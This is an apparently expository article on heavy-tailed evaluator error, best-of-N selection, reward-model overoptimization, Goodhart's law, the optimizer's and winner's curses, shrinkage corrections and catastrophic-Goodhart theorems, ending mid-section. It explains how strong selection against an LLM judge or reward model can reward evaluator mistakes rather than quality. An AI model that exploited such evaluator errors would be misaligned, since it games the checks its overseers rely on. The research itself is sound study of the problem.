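# Heavy-tailed evaluator error and why the highest scores can select for evaluator mistakes

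## Quality, evaluator error and ways of selecting by score

People make many decisions by scoring options and keeping the one with the highest score. Universities do this with applicants. Developers of language models do it with answers, having a model write several and an evaluator, often a second model, grade them. No evaluator is exact, so choosing the highest score favours both good options and overrated ones. Which kind is more common among the very highest scores depends largely on the evaluator's rarest and largest mistakes. Statisticians call the error heavy-tailed if mistakes become rare only slowly as they grow in size. When the error is heavy-tailed, strong selection can pick almost only overrated options.

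*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tested selection by score on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Each prompt had four answers from various models. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100, and the highest-scoring answer was selected, with ties broken at random. A reference score from the dataset served as a proxy for real quality. GPT-5 picked the best of the four answers 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for random selection. Its picks achieved 21% of the quality gain that perfect selection would have achieved over random selection.

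That judge helped only a little, but other fallible judges help much more. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), language models picked the best of N answers to open-ended questions, and the gain over a single answer grew from 7.8 points at N = 4 to 17.2 points at N = 40. A language model from the same family as one of the judges measured the gain, so mistakes common to both would not show. Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84.8% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, using computing power equal to 256 samples and a learned scoring model that chose among them without the answer key. A theory of evaluator error has to explain these successes as well as the failures.

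### Splitting the score

Write V for the quality of an output, by the standard the evaluator is meant to apply, and U for the score. The error X is the difference between them, so that

U = V + X.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) uses this notation. The equation requires almost no assumptions, because X is defined as the score minus the quality, with both on a common scale. Later assumptions concern how X is distributed and whether it varies with V.

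Only differences in error between competing outputs affect the choice. A judge who marks every answer to one question ten points too high still ranks those answers correctly. This is one reason overall agreement with a reference is a poor guide to selection. In Landesberg's data, the correlation between GPT-5's scores and the reference scores was 0.47 across all answers but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Much of the overall correlation came from agreement about which prompts tended to get good answers.

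People make several different complaints about selecting by score, and they are easy to confuse. Set the zero of each scale so that unselected outputs average zero on both quality and error. Then, in rising order of strength, the complaints are:

1. The top output is overrated. Its expected error is above zero.
2. Most of its score is error. Its expected error is larger than its expected quality.
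3. It is no better than an unselected output. Its expected quality is zero.
4. It is worse than an unselected output. Its expected quality is below zero.

If an output has a high score but is no better than average, its score must come from error. However, a score can be mostly error even when the output is better than average. Suppose quality V and error X are independent, follow Gaussian (bell-curve) distributions with mean zero, and add up to the score. The expected quality of an output with score u is then u × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses this formula as a baseline. If the error has twice the standard deviation of quality, it has four times the variance, so an output that scores 10 has an expected quality of 2 and an expected error of 8. Four-fifths of its score is error, but it is still expected to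 be two units better than the average output, and an output that scores 20 is expected to be four units better.

The top-scoring output can be worse on average than one chosen at random only if the evaluator's error depends on quality, so that the evaluator overrates poor outputs more, or more erratically, than good ones. If the error has the same distribution at every level of quality, a better output is always at least as likely as a worse one to score above a given threshold, so selecting by score cannot lower average quality.

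### Light and heavy tails

The tail of a distribution describes how fast the probability of extreme values shrinks. *The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails*, by Nair, Wierman and Zwart, uses the exponential distribution to separate heavy tails from light ones. A variable X is heavy-tailed if, for every rate μ > 0, the ratio of P(X > x) to e^(−μx) is unbounded as x grows; otherwise it is light-tailed. This means that no constant multiple of a decaying exponential, however slow the decay, stays above a heavy tail. The definition concerns the right-hand tail, where the evaluator's errors are overratings.

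The table gives the probability of exceeding ten and twenty units for a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, an exponential with mean 1, and a Pareto distribution with minimum 1 and exponent 2, for which P(X > x) = 1/x².

| Distribution | Tail | P(X > 10) | P(X > 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | light | about 8 × 10⁻²⁴ | about 3 × 10⁻⁸⁹ |
| Exponential | light (the boundary) | about 5 × 10⁻⁵ | about 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
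| Pareto | heavy | 1 in 100 | 1 in 400 |

Doubling the distance makes the Pareto event four times rarer. For the Gaussian it turns one practical impossibility into a far more extreme one.

Whether an error is heavy-tailed depends on how slowly the probability of extreme errors falls off, not on how large the error usually is. A Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 10 exceeds ten units about 16% of the time, far more often than the Pareto error does. But it is still light-tailed, and its probability of exceeding a hundred units is only about 8 × 10⁻²⁴, compared with 1 in 10,000 for the Pareto error. So a sloppy evaluator can have light-tailed error, while an evaluator that is accurate on nearly everything can have heavy-tailed error if it is very occasionally wildly wrong.

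The distinction matters for selection because a score is the sum of two independent variables, quality and error. When the sum of two independent Gaussian variables with equal spread is very large, the most likely reason is that both are fairly large. When the sum of two independent heavy-tailed variables is very large, Kwa and colleagues note, the most likely reason is that one of them is extreme. If error has a much heavier tail than quality, an extremely high score is therefore most probably due to a very large error.

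Strictly speaking, a judge that scores from 0 to 100 cannot make heavy-tailed errors, because its errors are bounded. Neither can any model that accepts only finitely many inputs. Kwa and colleagues treat an error as heavy-tailed in practice if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over its range. The theorems about limits are therefore idealisations, and how closely a real system follows them is an empirical question.

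Selecting by score can fail even without heavy tails. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) considers questions whose answers are either right or wrong and treats selection as a competition between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose both groups have Gaussian scores, with the right answers scoring higher on average but the wrong ones varying more. The highest of m Gaussian draws lies roughly σ√(2 log m) above the mean, where σ is the standard deviation. The difference in averages therefore decides the outcome in a small batch, but as the batch grows, the difference in spread outweighs it and the chance of selecting a right answer falls towards zero. Since neither group has heavy-tailed scores, this failure comes entirely from the way error depends on quality, which needs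 to be treated separately from the weight of the tails.

### Goodhart's law and its variants

Goodhart's law is the general idea that optimizing for a measure makes it less reliable. In a 1975 discussion of monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart remarked that observed statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces the later, more familiar wording through Keith Hoskin to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

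That sentence covers several mechanisms. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four:

- Regressional Goodhart: selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for the difference between the measure and the goal. A coach who drafts basketball players on height alone, to borrow the example in *Embedded Agency* (2019), gets tall players who are less good than their height suggests.
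- Extremal Goodhart: selection pushes into a region where the relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. Wind gauges may read too low in winds stronger than their design allows, so a link between readings and damage that holds on ordinary days fails in a storm.
- Causal Goodhart: someone intervenes on the measure, or on something upstream of it, and breaks the link to the goal. A teacher who raises grades by rewriting them adds nothing to what the pupils have learned.
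- Adversarial Goodhart: another agent with different aims exploits the measure. In the well-known (and possibly invented) story from colonial India, the authorities paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the reward.

The split U = V + X with independent error is a model of the regressional kind, which is closely related to the optimizer's curse in decision analysis. Manheim and Garrabrant describe this kind as unavoidable. In their simple version, with Gaussian noise, it is also mild, because the selected output is worse than its score but still better than average. Heavy tails make it much more serious. Error that depends on quality moves the model towards the extremal kind, since the evaluator may be reliable on ordinary outputs and unreliable on strange ones.

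El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, classify Goodhart's law by its effect rather than its cause. They use the correlation between measure and goal among only the top-scoring options. If it is near zero, further selection is useless and they call the law weak; if it is negative, further selection is harmful and they call the law strong. These labels describe the effect of selecting slightly harder, which can differ greatly from the effect of selecting compared with not selecting at all. In one of their examples, quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential. With an average error of 0.1, expected quality rises from 0.5 to about 0.9 as the score threshold rises, then stays there however high the threshold goes. This is a weak Goodhart's law by their definition, even though selection has brought expected quality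 close to its maximum. Similarly, quality can fall from a peak as selection gets stricter and still be above the average of unselected outputs.

### Three models of optimization

"Selecting hard" can refer to several procedures, and a theorem about one may not apply to the others. All of them start from a base distribution, which is the distribution of a model's outputs before any selection.

The simplest method is to set a threshold t, keep every output that scores at least t, and treat those outputs as equally acceptable. One then studies how their expected quality, E[V | U ≥ t], changes as t rises. Mathematicians like this model because it turns optimization into a conditional expectation. Kwa and colleagues suggest that it could describe an agent that takes any action that is good enough.

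Many systems use best-of-N, the method Landesberg tested, which draws N outputs, scores them and keeps the one with the highest score. The chosen output comes from the top 1% of the base distribution with probability 1 − 0.99^N, which is 4% at N = 4, 47% at N = 64 and 92% at N = 256. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Whether or Where?* that a defect confined to the top percentile of scores can determine how well a system performs while barely changing any average over all outputs, and most tests of evaluators report such averages.

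Gui and colleagues also stress that best-of-N uses only the ranking of the scores. Replacing every score with its logarithm, or with any other increasing function of it, can make a heavy-tailed score light-tailed, but the same output still wins. Predicting how best-of-N will behave therefore requires knowing how good the top-ranked outputs are, not just how spread out the evaluator's scores are.

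Training changes the model itself. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first fit a reward model, which learns from people's preferences to score outputs, and then adjust the language model so that its outputs earn higher scores. To stop it drifting too far they usually subtract a penalty, and the trained model π maximises

E[U] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π₀ is the base model and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution has moved from another:

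KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π₀(y) ),

with the sum running over all outputs y. It is the average, over the trained model's outputs, of the logarithm of the factor by which training has made each one more likely. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A model that has not changed has a KL divergence of zero.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) states the objective and its optimal solution, in which π(y) is proportional to π₀(y) · e^(U(y)/β). With β = 1, if one output scores ten units more than another, its probability relative to the other rises by a factor of about 22,000. Training, unlike best-of-N, therefore responds to the size of the scores as well as their order. The formula also shows why the exponential is a natural boundary between light and heavy tails. It gives a proper distribution only if the average of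 e^(U/β) over the base model's outputs is finite, and for a heavy-tailed score that average is infinite for every value of β. No optimum then exists, because some further shift towards rarer, higher-scoring outputs always adds more to the expected score than to the KL penalty. This makes possible what Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart, in which the score rises without limit while quality stays at its initial level.

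KL divergence also gives a rough common scale for the three procedures. Keeping only the top 1% of outputs by threshold costs log 100, or 4.6 nats. For best-of-N the usual figure is

log N − (N − 1)/N,

about 0.6 nats at N = 4 and 3.6 nats at N = 100. The derivation is short. Rank the base outputs by score on a scale from 0 to 1. The winner's position u on that scale has density N·u^(N−1), against a density of 1 for a single draw, so the divergence is the average of log N + (N − 1) log u, and log u averages −1/N.

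Beirami and colleagues proved that this expression, which researchers had long treated as exact, is an upper bound. It is close to the true value when the N draws are unlikely to contain the same output twice, as is usually the case with long free-form answers, but it can otherwise be far off. For example, if a model has just two equally likely outputs, best-of-N can at most make one of them certain, so the KL divergence cannot exceed log 2, about 0.7 nats, however large N becomes.

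However, equal KL divergence does not mean equal pressure on the evaluator. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement, and they advise against using KL divergence to compare methods. A model can drift a long way in directions unrelated to the score, and a small, targeted change can alter its behaviour a great deal while adding little KL divergence.

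## Why chosen options disappoint

An evaluator's scores can be right on average for every option and still be too high on average for the option that scores highest. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They wrote about decision analysis, in which analysts estimate the value of each available plan and recommend the one with the highest estimate.

Smith and Winkler's simplest example has three options, each worth exactly zero. An analyst estimates the value of each one, making independent Gaussian errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the analyst recommends the option with the highest estimate, and the highest of three draws from a standard Gaussian averages 0.85. On average, the client therefore expects 0.85 and receives zero, a difference that Smith and Winkler call the expected disappointment. It scales with the standard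 deviation of the errors, so if that were $10 million, the expected disappointment would be $8.5 million.

The expected disappointment grows with the number of options considered, though at a slowing rate. It is 0.56 standard deviations with two options, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. For 30 options, *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes a textbook figure of about two.

Disappointment is greatest when the options have equal value, because their estimates then differ only through error. Smith and Winkler also tried three options worth −Δ, 0 and Δ, with the same errors as before. A fault in their simulation made the published disappointment figures too low, and Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected them. With Δ = 1, the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time and the expected disappointment is 0.54, compared with 0.22 in the original paper. With Δ = 2 the figures are 92% and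 0.21, and with Δ = 3 they are 98% and 0.07. Disappointment shrinks as the gap between the best option and the rest widens, but more slowly than the original figures suggested.

The disappointment also shrinks when the options share their errors. Suppose two equally good options are each as likely to be rated too high as too low by some fixed amount. If the errors are independent, the winner is overrated 75% of the time, because an overrated option wins whenever there is at least one. If the errors are always identical, the winner is overrated only half the time and its average error is zero.

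The general proof takes a few lines, and Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, sets it out. Let c be the option with the highest score and b the option with the highest quality. Then U_c ≥ U_b, because c won, and V_c ≤ V_b, because b really is the best. Subtracting quality from score gives

X_c = U_c − V_c ≥ U_b − V_b = X_b.

The true values alone determine which option is b, so if the scores are unbiased, X_b averages zero. X_c must then average zero or more, and its average is above zero whenever the wrong option has some chance of winning.

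This argument holds whether the errors have light tails, as in a Gaussian distribution, or heavy tails, as in a Pareto distribution. The errors can also be correlated, as long as their average is finite and equals zero whatever the true values are. The proof shows only that the forecast of the winner's value is too high on average. The client in the three-option example still loses nothing by following the advice, since every option was worth the same. When the options do differ, the highest estimate picks the best one more often than chance would.

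### The winner's curse

Oil companies had encountered a version of this problem decades earlier. AAPG Explorer's *Bid Winners Can Face 'Curse'* traces the term "winner's curse" to a 1971 article by Ed Capen, Robert Clapp and William Campbell, who worked for the oil company Arco. Arco had bought everything it bid on at one lease sale, which strained its budget for a couple of years, and the three men had to prevent a repeat. They hypothesized that "the highest bidder tends to be one who has overvalued the prize." *On Competitive Bidding* quotes this hypothesis and supports it with a more general model.

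Thaler (1988) explains the mechanism in *The Winner's Curse* with the example of companies bidding for a tract of land. Suppose the tract holds the same amount of oil whoever drills it, and each company's experts estimate its value without bias. Some estimates will still be far too high, and the companies with those estimates will tend to bid the most. The more rivals a company outbids, the more likely it is to have overestimated the value. Capen, Clapp and Campbell remarked that a bidder might feel fine about winning against two or three others, but ought to feel ill after winning against 50.

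In the 1969 sale of leases on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids $370 million. Thaler calls such gaps consistent with a winner's curse but not proof of one. The leases' later returns are better evidence. Researchers disagree about whether winners lost money, but the evidence that they paid too much is firmer. Mead, Moseidjord and Sorensen examined 1,223 leases in the Gulf of Mexico and found that 62% were dry and that the average loss per lease was $192,128 in present value. Using different assumptions about prices and discount rates, Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau found that the companies had made profits, but calculated that 12 of the 18 most active bidders would have earned more by scaling down all their bids.

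A classroom experiment by Bazerman and Samuelson, which Thaler also describes, gives a cleaner test. In 48 auctions, business students bid for jars of coins and other objects, each worth $8. Their estimates averaged $5.13, but the winning bids averaged $10.01. The winners overpaid on average, even though the students as a group underestimated the value, because the winning bid came from whoever was most optimistic.

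In an auction, many evaluators judge one object, whereas an analyst following Smith and Winkler's procedure judges many objects. The statistics are much the same, but the consequences differ. An auction winner pays a price that reflects the overestimate and can end up worse off than someone who never bid. A developer who keeps the highest-scoring of several answers is worse off for the evaluator's mistake only if that answer is worse than the alternatives. Smith and Winkler call the gap between outcome and estimate "postdecision surprise", a term from a 1984 article by Harrison and March that suits the developer's milder case well.

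### How much of a high score to believe

If scores are unbiased, outputs of quality v have an average score of v. To interpret a winning score, however, one needs the average quality of outputs that score u. When quality and error are independent Gaussian variables with mean zero, the formula that Gao and colleagues use as a baseline gives this average, and it takes only a few steps to derive.

Look for a constant k that makes the remainder V − kU uncorrelated with the score U. Since quality and error are independent, the covariance of V with U is just Var(V), so

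Cov(V − kU, U) = Var(V) − k(Var(V) + Var(X)).

This is zero when k = Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)). The remainder and the score are jointly Gaussian, and jointly Gaussian variables with no correlation are independent. The remainder therefore averages zero whatever the score is, which leaves

E[V | U = u] = u · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)).

This is the simplest form of regressional Goodhart. The fraction k does not depend on u, so a higher score always means higher expected quality.

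In best-of-1000 selection with quality and error each of variance 1, the scores have variance 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of n independent draws lies below z with probability F(z)ⁿ, where F(z) is the probability that a single draw does. For 1,000 standard Gaussian draws, this gives an average highest draw of 3.24. Multiplying by 1.41 gives an expected top score of about 4.6, of which half, about 2.3, is quality.

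The winner's score is thus twice what the output deserves. Yet an output 2.3 standard deviations above the mean is better than about 99% of unselected outputs. The same calculation for other values of N shows how slowly the gains accumulate:

| N | Expected top score | Expected quality of the winner | Expected quality if the evaluator made no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
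| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

At every N, selecting with the noisy evaluator achieves 71% of the improvement that selecting with an exact one would. For Gaussian variables, this share equals the correlation between score and quality, which here is 1/√2. Landesberg's experiment with GPT-5 as judge allows a rough check. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was 0.27, so under the Gaussian model selection should capture 27% of the possible gain. It captured 21%, which is fairly close given that scores limited to 0 to 100 cannot be exactly Gaussian.

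In the Gaussian case, searching harder is still worthwhile despite the curse. Going from a thousand samples to a million adds more than one standard deviation of quality, and although the overrating also grows, it never cancels the gain.

### Shrinking the scores

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to stop taking estimates at face value. Before looking at the scores, the decision-maker writes down a prior, which is a probability distribution for the true values, along with a description of how accurate the estimates are. Bayes' rule then combines these with the scores to give each option a posterior mean, its expected quality in light of all the evidence. In the Gaussian case with independent errors and a known prior mean m, this is a weighted average,

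k · U + (1 − k) · m,

with the same k as before. The calculation pulls every score towards the prior mean, and pulls harder when the evaluator is noisier. Smith and Winkler describe such methods as "disciplined skepticism".

*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives a short proof that using the posterior mean as the forecast removes the disappointment. The choice depends only on the scores, and the posterior mean is by definition an option's average quality given those scores, so the forecast is right on average even for the winner. Picking the highest posterior mean also does at least as well on average as picking the highest raw score, because no other option has a higher expected quality given the scores.

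The two rules often pick the same option. If k = 0.5 and m = 0 for every output, scores of 6 and 4 become 3 and 2, and the output that scored 6 still wins. When all options have the same prior mean and the same k, shrinkage changes how good we should expect the winner to be, but not which option wins. For best-of-N with equally noisy Gaussian scores, shrinkage can therefore help a developer judge whether further sampling is worthwhile, but it cannot improve the selected answer.

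Shrinking the estimates can change their order when the evaluator is more reliable about some options than others. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated ranking 30 charities whose true effects had a standard deviation of 100 lives saved per million dollars. Estimates for half of them, the "grounded" charities, had an error of 50 lives, which gives k = 0.8. Estimates for the other half, the "speculative" charities, had an error of 200 lives, which gives k = 0.2. An estimate of 250 lives for a grounded charity therefore shrinks to 200, while an estimate of 600 for a speculative charity shrinks to 120, so the grounded charity moves ahead.

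Over ten thousand runs, a speculative charity topped the raw ranking 93% of the time, although speculative and grounded charities were equally good on average. When titotal compared the leading charity from each group, the raw estimates favoured the worse one about 70% of the time. After shrinkage, the comparison favoured the grounded charity in 90% of runs and the better one in 75%. Speculative charities had dominated the raw ranking because their noisier estimates were more likely to be very high.

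Similarly, if a judge graded one style of answer more erratically than another, the erratically graded style would get most of the top scores even if both styles were equally good on average. Shrinkage could correct for this, but only if someone knew which answers the judge graded less reliably.

### What the correction has to assume

The guarantee of no disappointment holds only if the prior and the error model are right. Suppose the evaluator's error has a standard deviation of 1, as in the best-of-1000 example, but its developer believes the standard deviation is 0.5. The developer will use k = 0.8 instead of 0.5, and will expect the winner's quality to be 3.7 when the correct expectation is 2.3. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* argues that people usually shrink scores too little, as this developer does, because ignorance leads them to choose priors that are too wide, and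 wider priors shrink scores less.

Collecting more scores does not solve this. A developer with a million scores can measure their variance very precisely and find that it is 2, but this could come from equal parts quality and error, or almost entirely from one of them. The shape of the score distribution is ambiguous too. Since U = V + X, swapping the distributions of independent quality and error leaves the distribution of scores unchanged, so a long upper tail may mean that a few outputs are superb or that a few errors are enormous. A developer should attribute almost all of a very high score to quality if quality is heavy-tailed and error is Gaussian, and almost all of it to error if the reverse is true.

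Methods in use rely on an assumption about whether true effects or measurement errors have heavier tails, sometimes without drawing attention to it. Companies that run randomised tests of product changes often launch the version that did best. In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) identify this practice as a source of winner's curse. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) at Meta developed a correction, described in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, that shrinks each experiment's result by its own amount. They report less bias than existing methods, in simulations and on Meta's own experiments, even when some of the model's assumptions fail. In the paper's 2025 version, each true effect has a Gaussian prior whose variance is random and follows an inverse-gamma distribution. Averaging over that variance gives a Student t distribution, which is heavy-tailed,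 while the measurement error stays Gaussian. Under this model, a huge measured effect is therefore probably real. That is reasonable when each result is an average over many users, because averaging tends to make the error Gaussian. There is no similar reason to expect Gaussian error when a language model grades an essay.

Separating quality from error requires checking outputs against a better standard, but checking a random sample gives the least evidence about the highest-scoring outputs, which are the ones that get selected. Suppose a developer checks 200 outputs chosen at random. The winner of best-of-1000 typically comes from the top 0.1% of scores, and there is an 82% chance that the sample contains no output from that range. The developer would then be extrapolating from the error of ordinary outputs to the error of the top-scoring ones.

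A small change to the earlier example shows how much harm this can do. Quality and error are still Gaussian with variance 1, but for one output in a thousand, regardless of its quality, a fault in the evaluator adds ten points to the score. A random check of 200 outputs will miss the fault 82% of the time, and the developer will then conclude that the error is Gaussian with a standard deviation of about 1. But a batch of 1,000 outputs contains at least one faulty score 63% of the time, and when it does, the highest score is almost certainly faulty and a little over 10. The Gaussian formula gives that output an expected quality of about 5, but the correct figure is about 0.2, barely better than for an output picked at random. A developer who knew about the fault would reject that output and take the best of those with ordinary scores, which has an expected quality of about 2.3. The correct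 adjustment therefore changes the ranking even though the evaluator is equally prone to error on every output. Shrinkage preserves the ranking in the Gaussian case because k is the same at every score, but k can vary with the score under other error distributions.

Charity evaluators face the same difficulty with much less data. According to titotal, GiveWell makes no explicit correction for the optimizer's curse, partly because nobody can observe the true spread of charities' effects or of GiveWell's errors. GiveWell does adjust individual estimates. For example, it multiplies the measured benefit of treating children for intestinal worms by 0.13, because the evidence that treatment raises incomes comes almost entirely from follow-ups to one experiment. As titotal points out, adding a general correction could count the same doubt twice.

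Some remedies do not require a prior. In *Inference on Winners*, Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey develop estimates and confidence intervals that account for choosing the option because it scored highest. A simpler approach, which *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* describes, is to score every option twice with independent errors, choose by the first set of scores and forecast from the second. The winner's second score is unbiased because it played no part in the choice. For the same reason, researchers test machine-learning models on data they did not use to select them. The method corrects the forecast, but it improves the choice only if the developer is willing to reject a winner whose second score is poor. It also depends on the errors being independent. In the faulty-evaluator example, a second judge without the fault would score the winner near zero and expose the mistake,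 but one with the same fault would give it another 10.

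## Proofs for error that is independent of quality

In the Gaussian examples above, quality made up a fixed share of every high score, so a higher score always meant a proportionally better output. With other error distributions, that share can shrink as scores rise, sometimes so fast that the highest-scoring outputs are no better than average. Several groups have proved which distributions lead to which outcome, assuming that error is independent of quality, so that good and bad outputs are equally prone to every size of mistake.

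Under this assumption, selecting by score cannot lower average quality, so the worst result of strong selection is no improvement. Kwa and colleagues call this result catastrophic Goodhart. A reader of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, the 2023 forum post that introduced the term, objected that ending up where one started is hardly a catastrophe. The reply was that the name echoes "catastrophic forgetting", in which a neural network learning a new task loses its skill at an old one but does not become much worse than random at it.

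### Why one term dominates a large sum

If two independent standard Gaussian variables sum to 10, each averages 5 with a standard deviation of about 0.7, so both lie between 3 and 7 more than 99% of the time. For two independent Pareto variables, each with P(X > x) = 1/x², the chance that at least one exceeds 100 is about 2 in 10,000, and the chance that both exceed 50 is about 1.6 in 10 million. Either event puts the total above 100, so fewer than one in a thousand totals above 100 come from two variables that are both above 50.

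The difference lies in how quickly each further unit becomes rarer. With a Gaussian density, a total of 6 is about 8,000 times more likely to come from 3 and 3 than from 6 and 0. With a density proportional to e^(−√x), a total of 100 is about 63 times more likely to come from 100 and 0 than from 50 and 50. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* explains that when tails fall off like e^(−x^c), a large total most likely comes from moderate amounts of both terms if c is above 1, and from a single huge term if c is below 1. At the boundary, c = 1, the distribution is exponential, and every split of a given total between two independent variables with the same mean is equally likely.

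Mathematicians call a distribution subexponential if, for two independent draws X₁ and X₂,

P(X₁ + X₂ > x) / P(X > x) → 2 as x grows.

The chance that at least one of two draws exceeds a large x is also about 2 · P(X > x). So the sum of two draws from a subexponential distribution exceeds x about as often as at least one of the draws does. For the exponential distribution with mean 1, the ratio of P(X₁ + X₂ > x) to P(X > x) is 1 + x, which grows without limit because most large sums come from two moderate draws. The subexponential condition is slightly stricter than heavy-tailed, but Pareto, lognormal and other common heavy-tailed distributions satisfy it. *Convolutions of long-tailed and subexponential distributions* (Foss, Korshunov and Zachary, 2008) develops the general theory of such sums.

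An output with one more unit of quality needs one unit less error to reach a given high score. If the error is standard Gaussian, this helps a great deal, since fewer than 1% of the errors above 4 are also above 5. With the Pareto error it helps almost not at all, since 98% of the errors above 100 are also above 101. A good output then has hardly any advantage over a bad one in reaching the highest scores.

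### Two limits for threshold selection

Kwa and colleagues formalize this comparison in two theorems about keeping every output that scores at least t. Both theorems assume that quality V and error X are independent. Their results on training with a KL penalty are separate.

Their Theorem 5 covers heavy-tailed error. It has three further conditions:

- V has a finite mean.
- X is subexponential.
- For some p > 1, the ratio t^p · P(V > t) / P(X > t) tends to zero.

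Under these conditions, E[V | U ≥ t] tends to E[V], the average quality without selection. The third condition requires the error's tail to be heavier than the quality's tail by more than a factor of t. Any light-tailed quality meets it, because a subexponential tail eventually exceeds a decaying exponential by more than any power of t.

Theorem 6 covers very light-tailed error, where P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) tends to zero as t grows. Gaussian error meets this condition. If quality V has a finite mean and no upper limit, then E[V | U > t] grows without limit, whatever kind of tail V has.

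Theorem 6 has the shorter proof. It compares outputs with quality below any chosen level c to outputs with quality above c + 1. An output in the lower group needs an error above t − c to pass the threshold t, while one in the upper group can pass with an error of t − c − 1. As t grows, the larger error becomes much rarer relative to the smaller one. Standard Gaussian errors above 5 are 0.9% as common as those above 4, and errors above 11 are only about 0.0025% as common as those above 10. The share of selected outputs with quality below c therefore falls towards zero. The few that remain cannot pull the average down by being extremely bad, because selection also favours the better outputs within the lower group. Since c can be any level, the expected quality of selected outputs grows without limit as t increases.

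The condition on X also excludes distributions whose tails fall in sudden jumps. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, a 2023 forum post with an earlier version of both proofs, sets this case as an exercise. Suppose quality is standard Gaussian and errors come only in sizes of 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, with probabilities proportional to e^(−x^1.5), so that the tail is lighter than any exponential. A threshold of 1,100 mostly selects outputs with an error of 1,000 and a quality of about 100. A threshold of 9,000 mostly selects outputs with an error of 10,000 and ordinary quality, because an error of 10,000 is more likely than a quality of 8,000. As the threshold increases, expected quality keeps rising and falling without converging.

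### How the proof of Theorem 5 works

Write f for the density of quality, and let

Q(v) = P(X > t − v) / P(X > t).

This is how many times more often an output of quality v passes the threshold than an output of quality zero. The expected quality of the selected outputs is then

E[V | U ≥ t] = ∫ v f(v) Q(v) dv / ∫ f(v) Q(v) dv.

If Q were 1 everywhere, the numerator would be the ordinary average of V and the denominator would be 1. It remains to show that the effect of Q's departures from 1 vanishes as t grows.

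Kwa and colleagues do this by dividing the possible values of quality into four regions at −h, h and t − h. The margin h grows with t, but slowly enough that P(X > t − h) / P(X > t) tends to 1. For example, suppose that P(X > x) = 1/x² and that both tails of quality fall off as 1/v⁴ around an average of zero, with t = 10,000 and h = 100.

1. Quality below −100. Such outputs are very rare to begin with, and they need an error above 10,100, so selection makes them rarer still. Because quality has a finite mean, their effect on the average disappears as h grows.
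2. Quality between −100 and 100. Nearly all outputs are here. The best of them need an error of 9,900 and the worst an error of 10,100, and the first is only 4% likelier than the second. Selection therefore leaves the distribution of quality in this region almost unchanged.
3. Quality between 100 and 9,900. Quality and error must now both exceed 100 and together exceed 10,000. Large heavy-tailed sums seldom split this way. The proof uses subexponentiality to show that these cases are rare enough to have a negligible effect even though quality may be close to t. In the example they add about a millionth of a unit to expected quality.
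4. Quality above 9,900. Here quality reaches the threshold almost unaided. One such output would raise the average a great deal, but a quality that high is about 100 million times rarer than an error that high. This region adds about 0.0001 units.

Altogether, the outputs that score above 10,000 have an expected quality within about a thousandth of a unit of the unselected average. The theorem's third condition includes a factor of t because outputs in the fourth region have a quality of about t or more, so they must be rare enough to add little to the average.

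A limit theorem does not show how soon the decline begins. Kwa and colleagues simulated best-of-N with N up to 65,536, giving quality a standard deviation of 2 and most of the error distributions a standard deviation of 1. Score and quality then have a correlation of about 0.89, which is very good for an evaluator by ordinary standards. With Gaussian error, the winner's quality rose throughout. With lognormal or Student-t error, it rose and then began to fall. The peak came at an N between roughly 100 and 1,000 in five of the six combinations of error and quality distributions, and near the top of the range in the sixth, which paired the lightest-tailed Student-t error with heavy-tailed quality. With Lévy error, whose tail is so heavy that its variance is infinite, selection did not clearly improve quality at any N. Each result averages only 100 trials, so the positions of the peaks are rough.

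### Three outcomes when quality has a ceiling

The two theorems do not cover exponential error. It is not subexponential, and with mean 1 its ratio P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) stays at 1/e instead of tending to zero. Theorem 6 also assumes that quality has no upper limit, but on many tasks an answer cannot be better than correct. Gui and colleagues resolve both gaps for quality that lies within fixed limits.

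Their theorem uses the rate at which larger errors become less likely. If p is the density of the error, let

ψ(x) = −(d/dx) log p(x).

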